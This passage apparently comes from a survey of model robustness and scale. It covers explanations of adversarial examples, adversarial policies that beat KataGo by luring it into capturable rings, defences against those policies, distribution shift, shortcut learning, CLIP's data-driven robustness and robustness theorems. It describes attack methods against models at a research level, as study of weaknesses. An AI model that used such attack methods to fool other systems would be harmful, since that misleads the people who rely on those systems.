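A second objection is that some adversarial examples don't use patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, and Crawford and colleagues measured how common it is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting points. An attack that exploits a real pattern should also affect the other four, while one that exploits a quirk of a single network should hardly affect them. Attacks that hardly affected the other networks, which Crawford and colleagues call bugs, made up 51.4% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by at most 1/255, but only 0.1% when the limit was 8/255. Networks trained on attacked images that Crawford and colleagues had designed not to affect other networks did about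 as badly as guessing on ordinary photographs, which supports the distinction between bugs and attacks that exploit real patterns.

Removing fragile patterns from the training data can make a network more robust, but the benefit is limited. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set out of the patterns that an adversarially trained network relied on, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way was more robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy under changes of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at that size used fragile patterns again, so the network had apparently learned new ones from images that were supposed to be free of them.

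The experiment with mislabelled images is still the best single piece of evidence for any of these explanations. It is hard to see how a network could learn to recognise real frogs from slightly altered pictures of dogs unless the alterations carried real information about frogs. However, the experiment doesn't show that every attack works this way. It also relies on a human idea of what counts as a small change, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, though altered images can influence people's judgement too.

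### Concepts that share neurons

The third explanation is superposition, the sharing of neurons between unrelated concepts. On this view, a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than 100 concepts there has to let some of them overlap. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. If a_i is the strength of concept i and v_i its direction, the network's reading of concept j is

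a_j + the sum over all other concepts i of a_i (v_i · v_j)

where v_i · v_j measures how much two directions overlap. The sum is the interference. It is usually small because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many concepts a little so that their interference adds up, as in the example with 10,000 inputs.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. They controlled the amount of sharing by forcing all the information through fewer numbers than classes. They then calculated the best attack from the overlaps and compared it with the attack a standard search found. With 90 classes and 30 numbers, the two attacks had a similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When there were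 as many numbers as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

Transfer also depended on how the networks arranged the concepts. When the training data did not determine the arrangement, each network learned its own, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The results for more realistic image networks are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which process a picture as a series of patches, and made them reduce each picture to a few numbers just before the final answer. An attack that made one network mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. With only two numbers for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but that network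 classified only 58.7% of images correctly without an attack. With ten numbers, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.

The effect also occurs without such an artificial constraint. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps parameters small, can make a network use far fewer dimensions than it has. In networks with 384 dimensions available, stronger weight decay reduced the number that mattered from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

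Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represented 100 concepts with 20 neurons, networks whose concepts shared neurons more were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the sharing. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced sharing, and only indirectly. After adversarial training, a second network could more easily separate ResNet18's activations into distinct concepts, as one would expect if there was less sharing. They also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled images, arguing that a new network can learn from the tiny changes because they activate combinations of real, useful concepts.

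Some of their own results only partly fit this explanation. Networks were less vulnerable when pairs of concepts shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of sharing would predict. The arrangement of the concepts seems to matter as well as their number.

Superposition can't be the only cause, because logistic regression has no hidden neurons for concepts to share and is still very easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, and suspect it matters most when a network is short of capacity. In the recent studies of language models described earlier, most neurons had one main function and rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once, which raises further doubt about the role of superposition. But those studies used ordinary text,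 and an attacker looks for combinations that ordinary inputs don't produce.

### What the explanations predict about larger models

The linear explanation gives little reason to expect that adding parameters alone will make a network more robust. On this account, vulnerability depends on the number of inputs, because a picture with more pixels gives an attacker more places to make small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, however, that a deep network with enough neurons can, unlike a linear model, give the same answer everywhere near a training example. Ordinary training doesn't require this, so larger models should become more robust mainly when their training rewards resistance to attack.

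If fragile patterns are the cause, more data won't necessarily help either. These patterns also hold in new photographs, so they don't disappear as the training set grows, as coincidences in a small set would, and training a larger model for accuracy still rewards using them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the problem will remain unless developers explicitly discourage models from relying on such patterns.

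Superposition is the explanation under which larger models are most likely to be more robust, because with more neurons, fewer concepts have to share each one. But larger models also learn more concepts, so size helps only if the number of neurons grows faster than the number of concepts. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, has to choose among more than 128,000 tokens using a representation with 4,096 dimensions.

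Gorton and Lewis also argue that a network that shares less can hold fewer concepts, so it should do worse on ordinary inputs. This would explain why adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.1% to 87.8% in experiments by Crawford and colleagues.

The three explanations are compatible, and a single attack may exploit more than one weakness. None of them implies that a larger model trained in the ordinary way will be robust. They leave open how much more robust it will be than a smaller one, if at all, so that has to be measured.

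### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers might be easy to fool only because they aren't good enough yet. The board game Go is a useful test of this idea, because the best programs play far better than any human. Their opponents can only make legal moves, not tamper with pixels. Since the programs learn by playing against themselves, one might also expect them to have found and fixed their own weaknesses.

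Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But a new adversary trained against the corrected program found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

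Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to this adversary. With 4,096 search steps per move, which make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of games. With 10 million steps per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness. People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of their online games. The researcher even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win.

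KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost all 50 of its games against one of the new networks. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 search steps.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program. These attacks were adaptive, meaning they were designed with knowledge of the defence, and adaptive attacks have also defeated many defences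 for other kinds of model.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not legally make the capture it needed. The other attackers in the table used new versions of the ring. Human players see little difference between these rings and can easily defend against all of them, but a program that had learned to handle one version still lost to another.

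The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent, but it won only 4% at 4,096 steps. Another attacker, which needed 26% of that computation, beat the same program in 90% of games when the program searched less, but in 42% at 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attacker took little computation. They think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later versions.

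These results show that a program can be far better than any human on average and still lose reliably to a weak opponent that has found the right strategy. They are weaker evidence about scale, because KataGo's networks are small compared with large language models and none of these studies varied the number of parameters while holding everything else fixed. Explanations based on tiny changes don't fit Go very well, since the adversary leads the game into a strange position instead of slightly altering a familiar one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely meet such rings, so it can learn a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in almost every game but fails badly on a ring.

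## Distribution shift and shortcut learning

KataGo lost to opponents that had trained to find its weaknesses. But models also fail when nobody is looking for a weakness, because conditions in use differ from those in the training data. This difference is called distribution shift. Let P_train(x, y) be the probability that an input x and its right answer y occur together in the training data, and P_use(x, y) the probability that they occur together in use. There is a distribution shift if

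P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

By this definition almost every model in use faces some shift, so it helps to say what has changed. The same probability can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the input, and P(x | y) the probability of the input given the answer.

### What can change

Sometimes only the inputs change. Suppose an app learns to identify trees from summer photographs and people then use it in winter. P(x) is different because the branches are bare, but P(y | x) is the same because an oak without leaves is still an oak. A model that had learned the right answer for every possible picture would still work, but training corrects a model only on the pictures in the training set, so the app's answers for bare trees may be little better than guesses.

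The frequencies of the answers can change too. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough and a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. If half of a clinic's patients have flu in January, a patient with both symptoms has an 89% chance of having flu. If only 2% have flu in July, the chance is 14%. The disease looks the same, so P(x | y) hasn't changed, but P(y) has, and a model trained on January's patients will diagnose flu far too often in July.

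In the third case, the relation between input and answer, P(y | x), changes. A model that learned to price houses from sales ten years ago will be wrong today even about a house that hasn't changed. More sales records from the same year would not help, since they would contain the old prices too.

Data often shift in several ways at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100,000 models on 168 pairs of training and test data in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. Combined shifts usually reduced performance more than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little difference.

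Under distribution shift, unlike in an attack, nobody chooses the inputs to make the model fail, so the average error under the new conditions is often a better measure than the worst-case error. Even so, failures under a shift tend to come in clusters, because a single event, such as a hospital replacing its scanner, can change all of the scans on the same day.

### Shortcuts

A small shift in the data can greatly reduce a model's accuracy if the model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same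 arrangement. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: look at the shape, look at the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary held-out test can't distinguish between these rules because the held-out pictures follow the same pattern.

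The same thing happened with a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, which John Zech and colleagues studied in 2018. The training scans came from two hospital systems. About 34% of the scans from one showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other. The network could identify a scan's hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that one hospital placed in the picture. It scored a scan with pneumonia higher than one without it 93% of the time on held-out scans from the same two systems, but only about 82% of the time at a third. Ranking scans by hospital system alone would have achieved 86% on the first test.

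Like the fragile patterns that attacks exploit, shortcuts don't go away as data sets grow, as Geirhos and colleagues argue. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so most of a million photographs of cows will show grass too. A larger network doesn't necessarily help either, and can do worse on the minority of examples where the shortcut fails. The design of the network can matter more. A convolutional network could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

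Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

### Models that differ only when conditions change

Networks that learn a shortcut may all fail in the same way, but sometimes models from the same training procedure fail differently even though they do equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a procedure underspecified. Its data and loss allow many acceptable models, and the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the examples can affect which one the developer gets.

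Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies classified about 76% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, their average accuracy was about 20% and the standard deviation was about 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A developer who chose the copy with the best ordinary score would have learned almost nothing about which copy was best at pixelated images.

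Nobody can read from the parameters which rule each copy has learned, so to tell the copies apart, developers need a stress test, which is a test under deliberately changed conditions.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on unusual ones too, which makes it hard to tell whether one model is more robust to a shift than another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 78 standard models on the usual test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers had made by repeating the original collection procedure. All the models did worse on ImageNetV2, whereas people do about equally well on both. But a model's accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted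 its accuracy on the new one.

If β is this prediction, the effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it does better than predicted:

ρ(f) = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Suppose that standard models with 80% accuracy by day have 70% at night, and those with 85% by day have 76% at night. Here are three invented models:

| Model | By day | At night | Predicted at night | Effective robustness |
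|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Large | 85% | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| Small, with more varied training data | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |

The large model has no effective robustness, but it is the most accurate of the three at night and so the best choice for night-time use. Scale can therefore improve accuracy under a shift without improving effective robustness, and people who seem to disagree about scale are sometimes using different measures.

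Conversely, a model can beat its predicted accuracy and still be a worse choice than another model. Taori and colleagues tested models on short runs of video frames that look alike to people, scoring each model on the worst frame in each run. On one such test, adversarially trained models beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points. However, the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network with ordinary training.

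Across the 204 models in the study, most techniques meant to improve robustness did not help with natural shifts, which are differences between real, unedited pictures. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several of these shifts, and it did not do so reliably. One model trained on a billion Instagram images beat the prediction by 1.5 points. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google, one beat it by 1.1 points and the other fell short by 0.2.

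Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same close link between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data in satellite images and wildlife photographs. The link held for different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for one set of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the link can reverse when models memorise wrongly labelled examples and the data contain many irrelevant features, so that the models that do best on ordinary data do worst on shifted data. Scaling up can make this worse. For ordinary photographs, though, a more accurate model is nearly always the better choice.

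### The gains from web images

CLIP, the model that mistook a labelled apple for an iPod, also handled distribution shift much better than earlier models. It learned from 400 million images and their captions from the web, and it can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits best, with no further training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones by up to 75%. The best CLIP model and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On black-and-white sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 scored 25.2%.

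CLIP's improvement is unlikely to be a quirk of one test, because the model also did much better on art, on everyday objects in odd positions and on ImageNetV2, where it lost about 6 points compared with 12 for most earlier models. Researchers had spent years on special training methods without achieving similar gains. From these numbers alone, one could reasonably conclude that scale was solving the problem.

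But CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They found that the main cause was the variety of the training images. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with captions, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The captions made no real difference to effective robustness. The number of images by itself didn't either, since earlier studies had found that training on random subsets of the same data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Varying the size of the CLIP models hadn't changed it either.

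That is evidence against the idea that more parameters, or more of the same images, will produce effective robustness. It is weaker evidence against scaling in practice, because captions help indirectly. With captions, developers don't have to label every image, so they can collect hundreds of millions of varied ones.

The gains also have limits. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that fitting CLIP to ImageNet's training images raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy under natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP was more robust than standard models to natural shifts but generally no more robust on the paper's other tests.

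### Taking the drawings out

Varied training images could help in two ways. A model trained on images of dogs in many settings might learn a general concept of a dog that also applies to drawings. Or the web images might include many drawings of dogs, so a test on drawings would hardly count as a distribution shift.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by training a model without drawings. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art, in about 200 million web images. At least 7.9% of the images, or 16 million, were renditions. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs, and others on sets of the same size that included renditions. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition test sets and stray renditions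 from the photograph test sets.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was just as accurate on photographs but less than half as accurate on renditions. The researchers repeated the comparison with random web images at training-set sizes from 4 million to 57 million. At every size, the model without renditions had about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most of the rendition tests. Both models may have improved as the training sets grew, but more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

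Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger data sets. That seems plausible, but the largest set they compared was a seventh the size of the original CLIP's, and all the models used the same network design. They also found a benefit of scale. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so the models had learned something useful from the photographs.

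Training a model on many visual styles can help it handle a new one, but doesn't ensure that it will. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained models on photographs plus various other kinds of picture, keeping the training sets similar in size, and tested them on sketches. Models trained almost entirely on photographs were 19.5% accurate. Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles, but no sketches, raised accuracy to 30.1%. A model that had also seen sketches of the test classes reached 44.3%, so variety alone closed a little under half of the gap. When doodles were the unfamiliar style, even the most varied training failed.

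When the researchers added sketches of some classes to the varied training set, accuracy on sketches of the other classes fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the classes it had seen as sketches. To check, they instead added sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Adding relevant data can therefore do harm if it also introduces a misleading pattern, which a developer could not detect just by counting the images.

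### Generalizing better or covering more

These experiments suggest that large data sets help mostly by covering more kinds of input, and only partly by teaching models to handle inputs unlike their training data. For many purposes the difference hardly matters. Someone who wants an app to recognise sketches won't care whether it learned from photographs or from other sketches. If the web contains enough examples of every kind of input a model will receive, broader coverage is a good solution.

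A model trained on images from the web can do poorly on kinds of images that are rare there. The original CLIP was good at reading printed text in images but got only 88% on MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods, does better. When the researchers searched CLIP's training images, they found almost nothing that looked like MNIST. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* calls the hope that enough varied data will cover everything "a naive assumption". CLIP could also be close to guessing on unusual tasks, such as judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph.

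Developers can easily add handwritten digits to a training set once someone notices they are missing, but they can't yet add images from a new type of medical scanner or of a product that goes on sale next year. Users also have no easy way to tell whether the training data covers a particular input, especially when the developer keeps that data secret. A high score on a public test doesn't show that it does, because the test may consist mostly of the kinds of picture found in the training data, while the user's pictures are of a different kind.

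In the same CLIP study, five people sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. Their average accuracy rose from 54% with no examples to 76% after they saw one picture of each breed, and nearly all of the improvement was on pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP scored 93.5% with no examples, but fitting a simple classifier to a few examples of a task could lower its accuracy, which is a serious disadvantage when conditions have just changed and only a few examples are available.

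Changing a model's architecture or its training images can also help with distribution shift. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual transformers in a CLIP-style model with another architecture, Mamba. On one of five shifted versions of ImageNet, their model beat a standard CLIP model trained on a data set 167 times as large. Jeon and colleagues found that simple changes to the training images, such as random crops and colour changes, worked better overall than more elaborate methods. They also found that large ready-made models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, did well on simple images even under a shift but much worse on complex real-world ones.

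A power cut in San Francisco showed that a shift can make a system fail even under a condition it has met before. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said later that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

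Each dark traffic light was a familiar problem, but there were more of them than usual. Better perception might have reduced the number of requests, but the immediate bottleneck was the people answering them. Testing one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed that bottleneck.

### Language models under unfamiliar conditions

Such experiments are harder to run on the leading language models because outsiders don't know what was in the training data and so can't tell what would be new. They can instead change familiar tasks slightly. Kelly and colleagues took this approach in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that some earlier model had missed. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% on the sixteen-try measure.

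About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Another 8% look like shortcuts, where the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that had changed. For instance, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. An AI model assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate. The types of question that people found easiest tended to be hard for the models.

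Letting a model reason for longer helped with some of these failures. Gemini 4 Carbon passed the sixteen-try test on 55.1% of the mathematical and rule-following families at its low reasoning setting and on 97.5% at its high setting. On the vision families, its pass rate rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Extra computation while answering therefore seems to reduce reasoning errors much more than visual errors.

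Another kind of test changes how text is split into tokens without changing the text itself. A model that normally receives "unhappy" as "un" and "happy" might instead receive "unh" and "appy". The word is the same to a human reader, but the model has rarely if ever seen it split that way. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tried this in 27 languages. With random splits, Qwen3 models' scores on questions about a passage of text were lower than normal by 14.6% at 4 billion parameters, 12.0% at 8 billion and 10.8% at 14 billion. On mathematics problems, the relative drops were 21.1%, 19.9% and 16.2%.

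Larger models did only modestly better. Model family made a bigger difference. Averaged over six tasks, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% and the similarly sized Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%. In one task, training on many different splits of the same English questions raised accuracy on randomly split text from 71.8% to 74.8%. But accuracy on normal text rose too, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss stayed just under 9%. The invented large model likewise improved under the shift without narrowing the gap.

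Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, interfered with the output instead. Whenever a model was about to start a new word, they blocked its first choice, so it had to phrase its answer differently. They then took the school mathematics problems that a model could normally solve and measured how many it still got right. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests rather than merely continue text.

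| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 8% | 48% |
| 32 billion | 59% | 93% |
| 72 billion | 39% | 85% |

Larger models were much more robust overall, but the largest was not the most robust in either column. Instruction tuning also helped a great deal at every size in the table except the smallest. Most of these models were tested on only 100 problems, so small differences mean little. The pattern also varied between model families. Instruction tuning made almost no difference to Llama-3.1 at 8 billion parameters but a large difference at 70 billion.

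Some tasks allow no alternative wording. When Kamijo and colleagues blocked models' first choices in computer code, nearly every program failed, whatever the model's size, because Python has no synonym for "return". Multiple-choice scores also fell towards guessing at every size, because blocking the letter of the right answer forces the model to give a wrong one. These failures are not evidence of poor reasoning, and increasing scale could not be expected to prevent them.

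## What theory says about model size and robustness

Larger models did better in several of the experiments above, and there is a mathematical reason to expect size to help. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model needs far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. Other theorems describe conditions under which extra parameters don't help or even do harm.

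### A lower limit on size

A model is smooth if small changes to the input can cause only small changes in the output. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope between any two inputs:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / distance(x, x′)

A low Lipschitz constant limits how much a small change to an input can alter the output, even when an attacker chooses the worst possible change. If the constant is 2, for example, moving an input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2.

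Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain some noise, such as mistakes by the people who wrote them. If the model's average error on the training data is clearly below the noise level, it must have fitted some of the noise. For any such model, ignoring constants and logarithms,

Lip(f) ≥ √(nd / p)

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them while keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd, where d is the number of input dimensions. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million.

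| Parameters | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 7 |
| 4.7 million | 3 |
| 47 million | 1 |

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional data, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. On such data, any smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs. The chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels of −1 and 1 is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which can be rearranged to give the law.

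Nobody knows how well real images satisfy isoperimetry, so a critic could reject that assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without it, about n parameters may be enough. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) considers an intermediate case, in which smooth functions vary somewhat more than under isoperimetry. For models with many more parameters than examples, the guaranteed bound falls to about n√d / p, which reduces the requirement for MNIST from 47 million parameters to 1.7 million.

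The bound also depends on the law's constants. With those in Peter's version of the original law, the bound of 7 for a million parameters falls to less than 0.02, which is too low to rule anything out. The law is more useful for showing how the required size grows than for predicting the size itself.

Bubeck and Sellke made a prediction that they call highly speculative. Because neighbouring pixels are related, they guessed that MNIST behaves as if it had between 15 and 150 dimensions, so a robust network would need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, adversarially trained networks reached about 90% accuracy on attacked digits with around 200,000 parameters, and about 95% with 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the networks that researchers had trained to be robust had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck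 and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

### Why size alone is not enough

Under the law's assumptions, a smooth fit requires a large model. A large model, such as one with 47 million parameters, can be smooth, but the law does not guarantee that it will be.

Training might not find the smooth solution. Peter cites work on networks with a random, fixed hidden layer, in which only the last layer is trained. In the setting studied, these networks stay non-robust at any size, while another kind of network achieves the smoothness the law allows once it has about nd parameters.

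Even a smooth fit can be useless on new inputs. To show that about nd parameters can be enough for a smooth fit, Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training example and places a small, smooth bump around each one. It fits the training data perfectly, but its output is zero outside the bumps, and in high dimensions nearly every new input falls outside them.

The law also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise. This exception may cover language models. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter, and the next word of a text often can't be predicted with certainty, so such a model may never get below the noise level on most of its training data. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, that today's language models have enough capacity to fit their training data almost perfectly.

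Their main contribution is a version of the law for classifiers. The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness because multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 makes the constant 100 times larger without changing any answers. They instead measure robustness by the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Under assumptions like those of the original law, a classifier again needs about nd parameters to fit noisy data while keeping that distance large. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew as networks got wider. The distance is an average, so some inputs may still lie very close to an error.

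### Learning from examples in a prompt

A more direct argument for scale concerns in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied a simplified model that sees N examples of a task and then predicts the answer to a new one. Each answer is a weighted sum of d numbers plus noise, and the weights differ from task to task. An adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ. The model's expected error under the worst such shift is at most

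ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small term

where C₁ and C₂ don't depend on m, N or ρ, and m is the size of an attention head, a component that relates the examples to one another. A larger m shrinks the first penalty, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tolerable shift grows with √m, so quadrupling m doubles it.

This conclusion has two weaknesses. The second penalty doesn't depend on m, so for a fixed number of examples, the shift that the bound guarantees the model can tolerate eventually stops growing as m increases. The dependence on m is also open to question. The factor √(d/m) comes from the proof's "scaling assumptions" about how sensitive the model is, but the trained model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose formula doesn't contain m.

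The setting is also far from deployed models, since it has a single layer of linear attention and only linear tasks, whereas a commercial language model has many nonlinear layers and handles ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested 21 real language models by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters stayed above 70% accuracy until about 44%, 51%, 59% and 47% of the labels, respectively, were wrong. Robustness rose with size up to 3 billion parameters and then fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the 7-billion-parameter model having fewer layers, but in another family, a deeper model was less robust than a shallower one with the same head size.

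### Robustness can require more data

Extra parameters can't make up for missing information. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) considered two classes whose examples scatter around opposite points in d dimensions. The noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, but with many coordinates, a single training example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. If an attacker may change every coordinate by a small fixed amount ε, the number of examples needed is about

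n ≈ ε²√d

up to constants and a logarithm. For fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as much data as ordinary learning, a factor of 28 for d = 784. This holds for every model and every training method.

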